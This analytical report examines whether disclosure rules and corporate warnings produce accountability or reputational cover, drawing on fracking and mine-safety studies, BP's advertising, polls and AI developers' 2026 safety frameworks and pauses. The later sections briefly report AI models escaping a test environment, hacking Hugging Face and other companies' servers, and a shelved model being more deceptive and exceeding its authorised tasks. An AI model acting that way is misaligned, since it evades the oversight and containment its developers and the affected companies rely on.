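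Several checks support the result. Salt levels did not fall significantly in watersheds with only conventional wells, which the laws did not cover. Phosphorus and other measures unrelated to fracking showed no consistent change. Accounting for new wastewater rules and drilling standards made little difference to the estimate. However, the danger was modest to begin with. The same researchers had earlier found that fracking raised salt levels in many watersheds but left them well below toxic limits.

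The timing of the pollution suggests that companies handled wastewater differently after the laws. Salt levels near a new well peak between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when large amounts of wastewater come to the surface, and this peak was 22% smaller after the laws. In four states with suitable records, the chance that a watershed would have at least one spill, leak or similar incident in a given month fell by about six percentage points.

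The forms gave the operator's name, the well's exact location, the dates of the work and the ingredients of the fluid that went down the well, but companies did not have to disclose anything about their wastewater. Once they had to list the ingredients, companies reported using a smaller share of hazardous ones, but the water improved about as much where the mixture had hardly changed. The forms therefore seem to have worked mainly by drawing attention to particular wells and their operators, who then took more care with anything that might embarrass them.

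### Who used the information

In May 2012, a month after Pennsylvania's rule took effect, the environmental group SkyTruth described one well in Beaver County using FracFocus, the public registry that holds most of the forms. The well was in a farm field about 300 feet from the nearest house, and the fracking fluid included 133 tons of chemicals. These details were more useful to the people in that house than a general warning about fracking would have been.

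Bonetti and colleagues measured this kind of attention across counties with shale deposits. After the laws, local newspapers ran more articles on fracking's environmental effects, local anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more common. Coverage and volunteering grew most in counties with higher incomes and more graduates, so the information may have most helped people who already had the means to use it.

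If public pressure made companies more careful, salt concentrations in the water should have fallen most where the pressure was greatest. The table compares the fall in different places. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups of places had really responded alike.

| Where salt fell more | Fall there | Fall elsewhere | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper existed before the law | 17% | 9% | 0.10 |
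| A local environmental group existed before the law | 13% | 9% | 0.09 |
| News coverage of fracking's effects increased | 20% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Local groups gained volunteers | 30% | 9% | 0.01 |
| More wells belonged to listed companies | 13% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Companies had to file sooner | 14% | 2% | 0.04 |

Bonetti and colleagues also report larger improvements where protests increased. All these differences are in the same direction, but they are not equally convincing. The first two comparisons are the easiest to interpret, because the law cannot have created newspapers that existed before it. They are also the weakest statistically, judged by the usual threshold of a p-value below 0.05. The differences for growing coverage and volunteering are clearer, but a local scare could have attracted volunteers and made the drilling company more careful even without the disclosure law.

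Every state let companies withhold the names of chemicals they considered trade secrets, and some asked for little justification. In 2017 campaigners sued Montana's regulator over what their lawyer called an "honor system". The water improved more in states that made secrecy harder to claim, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Filing deadlines seem to have mattered more, perhaps because a form that arrives months late is of little use to someone watching a stream for the effects of a new well.

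### Old records in a new place

The fracking laws released information that the public had lacked or could not easily find. By contrast, a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mining companies publish safety records that mine operators already had to report to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which posted them on its website.

The new requirement applied only to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) required these companies to include safety violations, related penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. They also had to file a Form 8-K, a notice to investors about important events, when they received certain serious orders from safety inspectors, such as an imminent danger order.

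Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports under the Dodd-Frank Act with mines whose owners did not. Both groups' records were already public, so the comparison isolates the effect of repeating them in financial reports. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the requirement, relative to the others. These safety gains came with a 0.9% fall in labour productivity.

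Mining companies report injuries themselves and might have become more reluctant to do so, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell too. The law may not have caused all of the improvement. In April 2010, three months before it passed, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey was a listed company, and the disaster may have given other listed companies more reason than private ones to improve safety, even without the disclosure requirement.

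Investors' reactions suggest that the place of publication did matter. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. Socially responsible investment funds reacted particularly strongly. The typical share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in both places.

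The market reacted to old news, which in theory it should not do, apparently because many investors did not know that the agency's website existed or found its data hard to interpret. They did read company filings, which the researchers call "the billboards of the financial community". In terms of Fung and colleagues' action cycle, the information had existed for years without reaching an audience that could penalize a mining company for it. Executives may also have taken more notice of injuries that appeared in their own annual reports, though the published evidence concerns investors. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, investors will read their filings too, whatever AI disclosure laws require of the companies.

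Requiring disclosure to investors leaves out miners who work for private companies. In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, Woody says the sample included 151 mine owners registered with the SEC, and objects that a safety measure should cover every mine. Woody also thinks the rule stretches the legal idea of materiality, under which companies disclose what matters to investors, "to a breaking point". The size of the share price reactions partly answers the second objection, though not the first, because investors evidently thought some of the information mattered.

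### What BP's advertising was worth

From 2000 to 2008, after Browne's climate pledge, BP advertised itself under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum." It also replaced its logo with a green and yellow sun. In one television advertisement, a narrator asked whether people could drive a car and still have a clean environment, and answered, "We think so." The campaign won industry awards. In a 2008 survey, a third of respondents considered BP a green brand, and respondents ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies.

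The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill made it possible to estimate the value of this reputation. In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014) compared BP filling stations with stations in postal districts where BP had none. They excluded BP's immediate competitors, which might have changed their own prices because of the spill. The data covered prices at 5,526 stations and, at 4,997 stations, sales to drivers who paid with a fuel card for company vehicles.

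In May 2010, the first full month of the spill, margins at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the comparison stations, or about 18% of a typical margin. Sales to card holders fell by 4.2% that month and by 7.5% in June. Over the five months before officials declared the well dead, the drop in margins averaged only 1.1 cents. Margins had mostly recovered by the end of the year, but sales to card holders had not.

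Motorists punished BP, but only mildly, and part of the loss fell on local businesses with no influence over offshore drilling, because independent dealers own or lease most American filling stations. Company drivers may behave differently from ordinary motorists, who might have reacted more strongly or hardly at all.

Barrage and colleagues then asked whether drivers punished BP less where they had seen more of its earlier advertising. Simply comparing cities could mislead, because BP might have advertised most where people already liked it. The researchers therefore used election calendars. Candidates buy a lot of advertising, which leaves less room for companies, and BP had advertised less in places with more elections for mayor, governor and senator. The law fixes the dates of these elections, so their timing should have no other connection with how local drivers felt about the 2010 oil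 spill.

With this method, margins fell by an estimated 1.5 cents or so a gallon over the course of the spill where BP had advertised an average amount. An extra $3.6 million of advertising reduced the fall by 1.44 cents, nearly all of it, but that is more than twice what BP had spent in the average market during the whole campaign. The estimate is also imprecise, and the real effect could be half as big. In a simpler calculation that ignored the elections, advertising also reduced the fall, though by much less. Neither method showed that advertising protected sales.

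Some weaker evidence suggests that the benefit lasted. BP lost about 6% of its share of filling stations in areas with less advertising in the months after the spill, as dealers switched to other brands, but had no detectable loss in areas with more advertising. These figures come from before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so something else may explain them.

Barrage and colleagues think BP's green advertising worked like insurance, by making people more willing to believe that the company had been unlucky. They did not measure anyone's beliefs, but their results are consistent with this explanation. The advertising protected BP more in districts with more hybrid cars and other signs of environmental concern, whereas advertisements for individual stations and their shops had no such extra effect there. If this explanation is right, the public was too generous, because the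 national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors.

This comes close to reputational cover, since the advertising softened blame for a disaster that BP had not taken enough care to prevent. But BP's advertisements praised the company instead of admitting a danger. An AI developer that warns of catastrophe might seem responsible and so receive the same leniency after an accident. Or the public might be less forgiving, because it could hardly blame bad luck for an accident the company had predicted. BP's experience can't show which is more likely.

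### Better prepared or better presented?

Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, found that the share prices of other oil companies that drilled in US waters also fell after the spill. Investors could expect stricter regulation and had new reason to worry about similar accidents. The researchers scored each company on how much environmental information it had included in its annual report before the spill, and companies with higher scores lost less.

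One explanation is that the disclosures were informative. A company that has prepared for accidents and new rules has something to report, and investors who read the report can reasonably expect the company to suffer less. Heflin and Wallace favour this explanation. The alternative is that companies with poor records wrote at length about the environment to look responsible, and investors believed them.

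Share prices alone are not enough to decide between the two. If investors recognised empty disclosures, the companies that published them would gain no protection. But Heflin and Wallace acknowledge in a footnote that if investors were fooled, a careless company with a long report would also lose less than a careful one with a short report. Investors had some reason to be sceptical, because other large oil companies had filed spill plans almost identical to BP's careless one.

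In the year after the spill, oil and gas companies wrote more about their plans for disasters, including companies that did not drill offshore in the United States. They did not write more about environmental spending, liabilities or lawsuits, which readers could have checked against figures or court records. Companies with worse environmental records were the most likely to add material about disaster plans, which looks like an attempt to repair their image. But their environmental performance then improved, so Heflin and Wallace conclude that the new disclosures were "not entirely window dressing". However, the spill had given these companies good reasons to improve whether or not they wrote about it.

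The basic finding is also uncertain. Other research on the same spill found the opposite association. Companies that disclosed more lost more, possibly because they faced greater environmental risks and were describing them.

### Cleaner drilling, but still drilling

The fracking and mine-safety laws required companies to report on every site the laws covered, including those the companies would rather have left out. Each record gave a name and a place, so a local reporter or an investor could connect it with a company that had something to lose. BP, by contrast, chose the subject and wording of its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, which made no claim about any particular rig that a critic could have checked before the spill.

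This contrast is suggestive, but it does not directly test compulsory against voluntary disclosure. Studies of the laws measured pollution and injuries, while studies of the spill mainly measured prices. A fair test would compare companies that published the same facts, some by choice and others because the law required it. Some fracking companies listed their chemicals before they had to, but they were too few and too unusual to support such a comparison.

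Even the disclosure laws that worked affected how companies operated far more than whether they operated. Bonetti and colleagues found that companies drilled slightly fewer new wells after the laws, but cleaner operation accounted for more than 90% of the fall in salt. The new wells produced as much oil and gas as before. Christensen and colleagues found that mining became safer and slightly less productive, but they did not set out to explain why mines open or close. Most motorists who avoided BP presumably bought their fuel elsewhere.

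Cost helps explain this. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2011 that better protection against leaks would add about $800,000 to the cost of a fracked well, and proper treatment of wastewater another $1.6 million. These are large sums for a well that costs $4 million to $12 million, but a company that does not drill gives up the entire profit. Public pressure had to make spills expensive, but stopping the drilling would have required much more pressure, or the kind of leverage that opponents of some mines had.

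People who live beside a fracking well may mostly want it to run more cleanly, but someone who opposes fracking because burning gas warms the climate gains almost nothing from a well that spills less water. Disputes about AI divide in the same way, between people who want developers to prevent intrusions and other accidents and people who do not want anyone to build a superintelligence yet. Disclosing incidents could satisfy the first group without addressing the second group's objection.

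The fracking study may understate how often disclosure stops fracking altogether, because it covers only 16 states that let fracking continue. New York, which banned high-volume fracking, is not in the sample. Publicity about chemicals in other states may have strengthened the case for that ban, but comparing the 16 states could not reveal that effect.

None of these researchers tested whether disclosure made fracking more acceptable to the people who lived with it. The growth in protests suggests that disclosure initially strengthened the opposition, but protesters are a small part of any county's population. Some other residents may have felt reassured once they could look up a well, and fewer spills may eventually have made the industry easier to tolerate. To find out, researchers would have had to survey residents' views before and after the laws took effect.

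## Experiments and polls on how warnings affect trust

Researchers have used experiments to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms, and whether sellers and advisers gain or lose trust by admitting something unflattering. They randomly assign what participants hear so that they can measure its effect on opinion. Surveys before and after a disclosure law would not show which changes in opinion the law had caused.

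### Catastrophe and present harms

Critics such as Kayser-Bril argue that warnings of extinction divert attention from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a favorable comparison afterwards.

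Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits. Overall, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

These experiments averaged 3,600 participants each. If one of that size had split its participants evenly into four groups, a comparison between two groups of 900 would have had a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, small enough to rule out a large fall in concern but not a slight one. Concern about immediate harms also started high, so it had plenty of room to fall.

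The result counts against the idea that frightening stories make ordinary people forget about biased software. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers as very serious without choosing between them, while a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Kayser-Bril's main example was Ursula von der Leyen, and a survey of the public could not show what influenced her. Hoes was cautious about the finding, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

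People can also be concerned about a danger without wanting politicians to deal with it first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named it. On these rounded figures, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue.

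Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long because extinction is hard to imagine and remote from their lives. In their message tests, concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that holds generally, a company is less likely to provoke organised opposition by talking about human extinction than by talking about layoffs.

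### Warnings that help sales later

A warning might also change what people think of whoever gives it. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed 71 Israeli smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes. Half saw a version with a health warning. The researchers then offered them packs at $2 each, to arrive either within a day or in three months.

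The warning reduced orders when delivery was imminent, but smokers who had seen it ordered more when delivery was three months away. Steinhart and colleagues found the same reversal when they varied how long ago people had seen the advertisement. The table shows the average number of packs or packages ordered or, for the hair-loss drug, the average rating out of 7.

| Product | Timing | With warning | Without warning |
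|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Artificial sweetener | Offer straight after the advertisement | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Artificial sweetener | Offer two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| Hair-loss drug | Rating straight after the advertisement | 3.17 | 4.29 |
| Hair-loss drug | Rating two weeks later | 4.94 | 3.35 |

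They argue that a warning makes a product less attractive but makes its advertisement more believable by presenting both sides. According to construal-level theory, people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. Side effects are details, so they fade with time, while the impression of honesty remains. In the hair-loss study, the warning made no difference to trust in the advertisement at first. Two weeks later, people who had seen the warning rated the advertisement's trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7, while those who had not seen it gave a rating of 3.35.

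A follow-up on memory supports this account. The researchers asked 100 women what they remembered of the sweetener advertisement. Most of those asked soon after seeing it recalled specifics, and only 21% of their recollections were as general as "I saw a warning". Among those asked days later, 63% of recollections were that general.

The samples were small, with about 18 people in each group of the cigarette study, and several differences barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Orders also varied widely among smokers who saw the warning and expected a long wait (average 5.16 packs, standard deviation 7.38), so a few very large orders could account for much of the gap. The pattern held across different products, but small studies that find an effect tend to overstate its size.

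Whether the effect extends to AI depends partly on the audience. Before each study, Steinhart and colleagues checked that people cared more about whether they could trust the advertisement than about the side effects. Someone choosing a chatbot might have similar priorities, forget the details of Amodei's essay and remember Anthropic as the honest company. A voter deciding whether anyone should build a superintelligence is unlikely to treat human extinction as a secondary concern. Executives also keep repeating their warnings, and the news keeps reporting them, so people have less chance to forget the details.

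Another difference is that AI executives chose to give their warnings. Steinhart and colleagues thought it might matter whether a warning was voluntary or compulsory, but they could not tell from their pilot studies, because most participants did not believe the warning they saw was voluntary. The public might also doubt that AI companies' warnings are voluntary, or it might trust the companies more for volunteering them.

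If warnings do sell AI products in this way, executives may not have planned it. The researchers showed the cigarette advertisement to 23 marketing professors, who on average thought opinions of the product were more likely to worsen over time than to improve.

### Advice from someone who has confessed

Unlike cigarette advertisers, who admit a fault in the product, advisers sometimes have to disclose their own conflict of interest, such as a commission on whatever they recommend. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied such disclosures using a jar of coins. One person examined the jar closely and advised another, who saw it only briefly from a distance and had to guess the value of the coins. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high.

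Advisers whose clients knew about this conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those whose clients did not. The clients became more sceptical, but not enough to make up for it. In an invented example, an adviser who thinks a jar is worth $15 suggests $18, and an unsuspecting client takes off $1 and guesses $17. If the client knows about the conflict, the adviser suggests $23, and the client takes off $4 and guesses $19, which is further from $15.

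Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra bias. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice exaggerate to compensate, and advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest feel morally free to pursue their own interests because the client has had fair warning. They examined both mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with ties to a drug company may believe their own biased advice, and that kind of bias is harder for a patient to correct for.

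Reputation could restrain advisers who want to keep their clients. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave a similar coin-jar task to advisers with reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition protects people less from AI, because those who don't use a company's products can't take their business elsewhere.

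The closest parallel in AI is an executive who recommends a rule to legislators after telling them that the company would profit from it. Cain and colleagues' findings suggest that the legislators would discount the advice too little. A warning about catastrophe concerns the product rather than the speaker's motives, but both mechanisms could still apply. A company that has warned the public may feel entitled to carry on, and one that expects people to dismiss its warnings as marketing may make them more dramatic.

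Both inferences are uncertain. The advisers in the experiment were individuals making quick decisions about small sums, whereas many people influence what an AI company does, and some of them may take its warnings more seriously than their managers do. Exaggeration is easier to check when a forecast has a date. The period covered by Amodei's forecast about AI agents taking over the internet ends in September 2027, although he said only that it could happen.

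### What happens when the speaker is an AI executive

Two opinion studies from 2026 used real warnings from AI executives. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, as calling AI a greater danger than nuclear warheads. The warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Musk is politically divisive, so people might respond differently to a less famous executive.

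*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that Engagious, an opinion research firm, ran to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules. Separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women used dials to register their reactions to a script. In late July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

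In August, Engagious used an account of OpenAI's models breaking out of a test environment and hacking Hugging Face in place of the three executives. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. OpenAI's specific disclosure gave campaigners a better argument than its chief executive's general warnings had.

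The comparison is informal, because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random and changed other passages too. For example, the August script acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for regulation may therefore depend less on the companies' warnings than the companies or their critics think. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

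### Believing the warning, distrusting the company

National polls can measure how many people hold such views. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) has the detailed results. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults that month (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted a third poll in September (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

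| Source | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
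| Landymore, on Politico's poll | Whether AI leaders' warnings of existential risk are a marketing stunt | 26% think so |
| Ortutay and Sanders, on the AP-NORC poll | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents gave both answers. Evan Greer's advice to take the danger seriously without trusting the "self-interested billionaires" was already a common position.

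Landymore concludes from the Politico poll that people who doubt the industry's sincerity are "a loud minority", which may be too generous to the industry. The 26% who see a marketing stunt are a minority, but the others could include people with no opinion and people who think the executives are sincere but reckless. People can also believe that a company means its warning and still think it should not be in charge of the danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

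In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that distrust of large technology companies also crossed party lines.

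Answers vary more between polls when people have to choose a policy. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Some of Politico's 48% might have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

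Opinions about who should regulate AI also depend on how the question is worded. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry, whereas 74% of voters in a Harvard/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). A company opposed to a new agency could cite the first result, and a legislator in favour of one could cite the second.

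Three-quarters of the public distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so the companies' warnings had not won them general favour. The warnings could still have helped their reputations somewhat if trust would have been even lower without them. The companies may also care more about the opinions of investors, officials and large customers, whom a national poll barely samples.

### Why before and after is not enough

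Measuring how much the September warnings changed opinion would require knowing what people would have thought without them. Quinnipiac asked one relevant question both before and after the warnings. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In late September, 53% did. The March poll covered 1,397 adults (Texas Scorecard, 2026), so the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is nearly 5 points, and the 2-point change could easily be chance.

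The warnings may still have had an effect. Pessimism had risen by 11 points in the year before March, and during the summer the public learned that AI models had broken into several companies' servers. Without the warnings, pessimism might have kept rising, in which case the executives' apparent candour reassured people. Or the warnings might have alarmed some people while something else made others more optimistic. The poll question may also have been the wrong one, because someone can fear a distant catastrophe and still find AI useful every day.

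Support for regulation did rise, by six points between December 2025 and October 2026 in Navigator Research's polls. Those ten months included the July intrusions, rising electricity bills that many people blamed on data centres, and a midterm campaign in which candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion. The fracking researchers in the previous section could compare watersheds covered by a law with others that were not. Coxon's and Amodei's warnings reached the whole country within days, so there was no similar group of Americans who had not been exposed to them to use as a comparison.

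There was also no clear "before", since AI executives had already warned of extinction in May 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. The same warnings may have persuaded one group and not the other, as in the first Engagious focus groups. Or people may have adopted the views of politicians they supported, such as President Trump, who was calling the danger a hoax.

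Interviewing the same people repeatedly would solve part of the problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,241 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, before the September warnings. A third round could show which individuals had changed their minds, but other events over the summer could also explain the changes. Comparing people who had heard the warnings with people who had not would not help much either, because people who follow the news differ from those who don't in many other ways.

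None of the experiments above randomly varied whether an AI company admitted a danger. One that did could assign participants to five versions of a news story about a developer:

1. The developer announces a product and mentions no danger.
2. Its chief executive warns that AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. The developer discloses that one of its models hacked another company.
4. An outside auditor reveals the same incident.
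5. The developer discloses the incident and halts the work that led to it.

Participants would then rate their trust in the company and their support for specific rules, such as compulsory audits. A rise in trust after the second story would be a sign of reputational cover, because the company has done nothing about the danger. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much credit a company gets for owning up, and comparing the third and fifth would show whether the public rewards action or is satisfied with words. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

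They should repeat the questions several weeks later, since Steinhart and colleagues found that a warning's effect can reverse with time. In the second survey, they could also tell all participants that the company's AI had caused a serious accident. If participants who had read the chief executive's warning blamed the company less than the others did, the warning would have worked like BP's green advertising. If they blamed it more, warning the public and then carrying on would risk the company's reputation.

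## What AI developers did after their warnings

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's response resembles that of the developer in the fifth version of the proposed news story, which discloses an incident and halts work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or stopped other work that autumn, so their warnings can now be compared with some of their conduct.

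When a company orders a halt to its own work, the halt can be a real constraint because the company gives up something it could have had. It counts as accountability only if outsiders forced the company to do it. Several of the acts below can't be judged yet, because the companies have released too little about them or because they are still under way.

### Stop rules that the companies wrote themselves

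Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The standard they used includes a strict stop rule with two linked thresholds. The first is for danger, for example a model's score on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The second is for protection, for example the share of harmful requests that the company's filters catch. If a model reaches the danger threshold and the company cannot meet the protection threshold, the company must stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

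No company came close to the full standard. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

The frameworks were particularly vague about stopping. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. A company that commits only to consider a pause can keep that commitment by discussing one, without pausing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

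These scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents require. The scoring also took some subjective judgement, although the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores. They concluded that the frameworks were better at helping companies develop their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

### How the promises to halt changed

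Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules since 2023, and both tightened some of them in late 2026.

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Commits to pause training if its safety measures fall behind its models | New stop rule |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Bars further development of any model whose risk is still "critical" after safeguards | New stop rule |
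| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard must withstand | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause whatever its competitors do, and introduces regular risk reports | Looser, but easier to check |
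| November 2026 | OpenAI | Reports new safety cases, and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Requires better security and alignment before it trains its next generation of models | Tighter, but not yet a formal rule |

OpenAI's 2025 exception requires the company to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, a careless company could lead a more careful one to lower its standards, a danger that Stelling and colleagues identify in several frameworks.

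Anthropic gave a similar reason for its February 2026 revision, which kept a weaker commitment to delay that depended partly on whether the company had a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. It also applies at any level of danger, so a company that accepts it has no obvious point at which it would stop alone.

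Anthropic had benefited from its reputation in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He does not mention the promise to pause, and nobody has measured how many people that promise attracted. If it did help Anthropic hire, the company kept those staff after dropping it. The February revision is therefore the best candidate for reputational cover in either company's record, but the case is incomplete without evidence of what recruits believed.

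In the same essay, Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", meaning if Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be built safely. This commitment would be far harder to enforce than the fracking limit of magnitude 0.5, because no test result would establish that Anthropic's belief had changed, and Anthropic itself would be the judge.

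### Two halts at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

Although their written promises had weakened, both companies gave something up in the autumn of 2026. The table shows what is known about three of their decisions.

| Decision | Reason given | Known sacrifice | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Eleven days of work on the most capable models | OpenAI |
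| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, reported on 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October | OpenAI |
| Pretraining delay, November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks on the next model | Anthropic |

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models and changed how it worked before resuming. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

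The pause constrained OpenAI, but it lasted only eleven days and was self-imposed. OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost, and the loss may have been smaller than it looks because computers that are not training a new model can do other work. The new restrictions could matter more because they also apply to later models. However, OpenAI could withdraw them, and outsiders have only the company's word that they are in force.

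This was at least the third interruption in about three months. OpenAI had stopped training after the Hugging Face breach, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called such steps a good start. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Repeated stops may mean that a company takes incidents seriously, or that it keeps restarting before it has fixed the cause. It is hard to tell which without the company's criteria for restarting.

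OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to confirm, since customers could see that the model had not come out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

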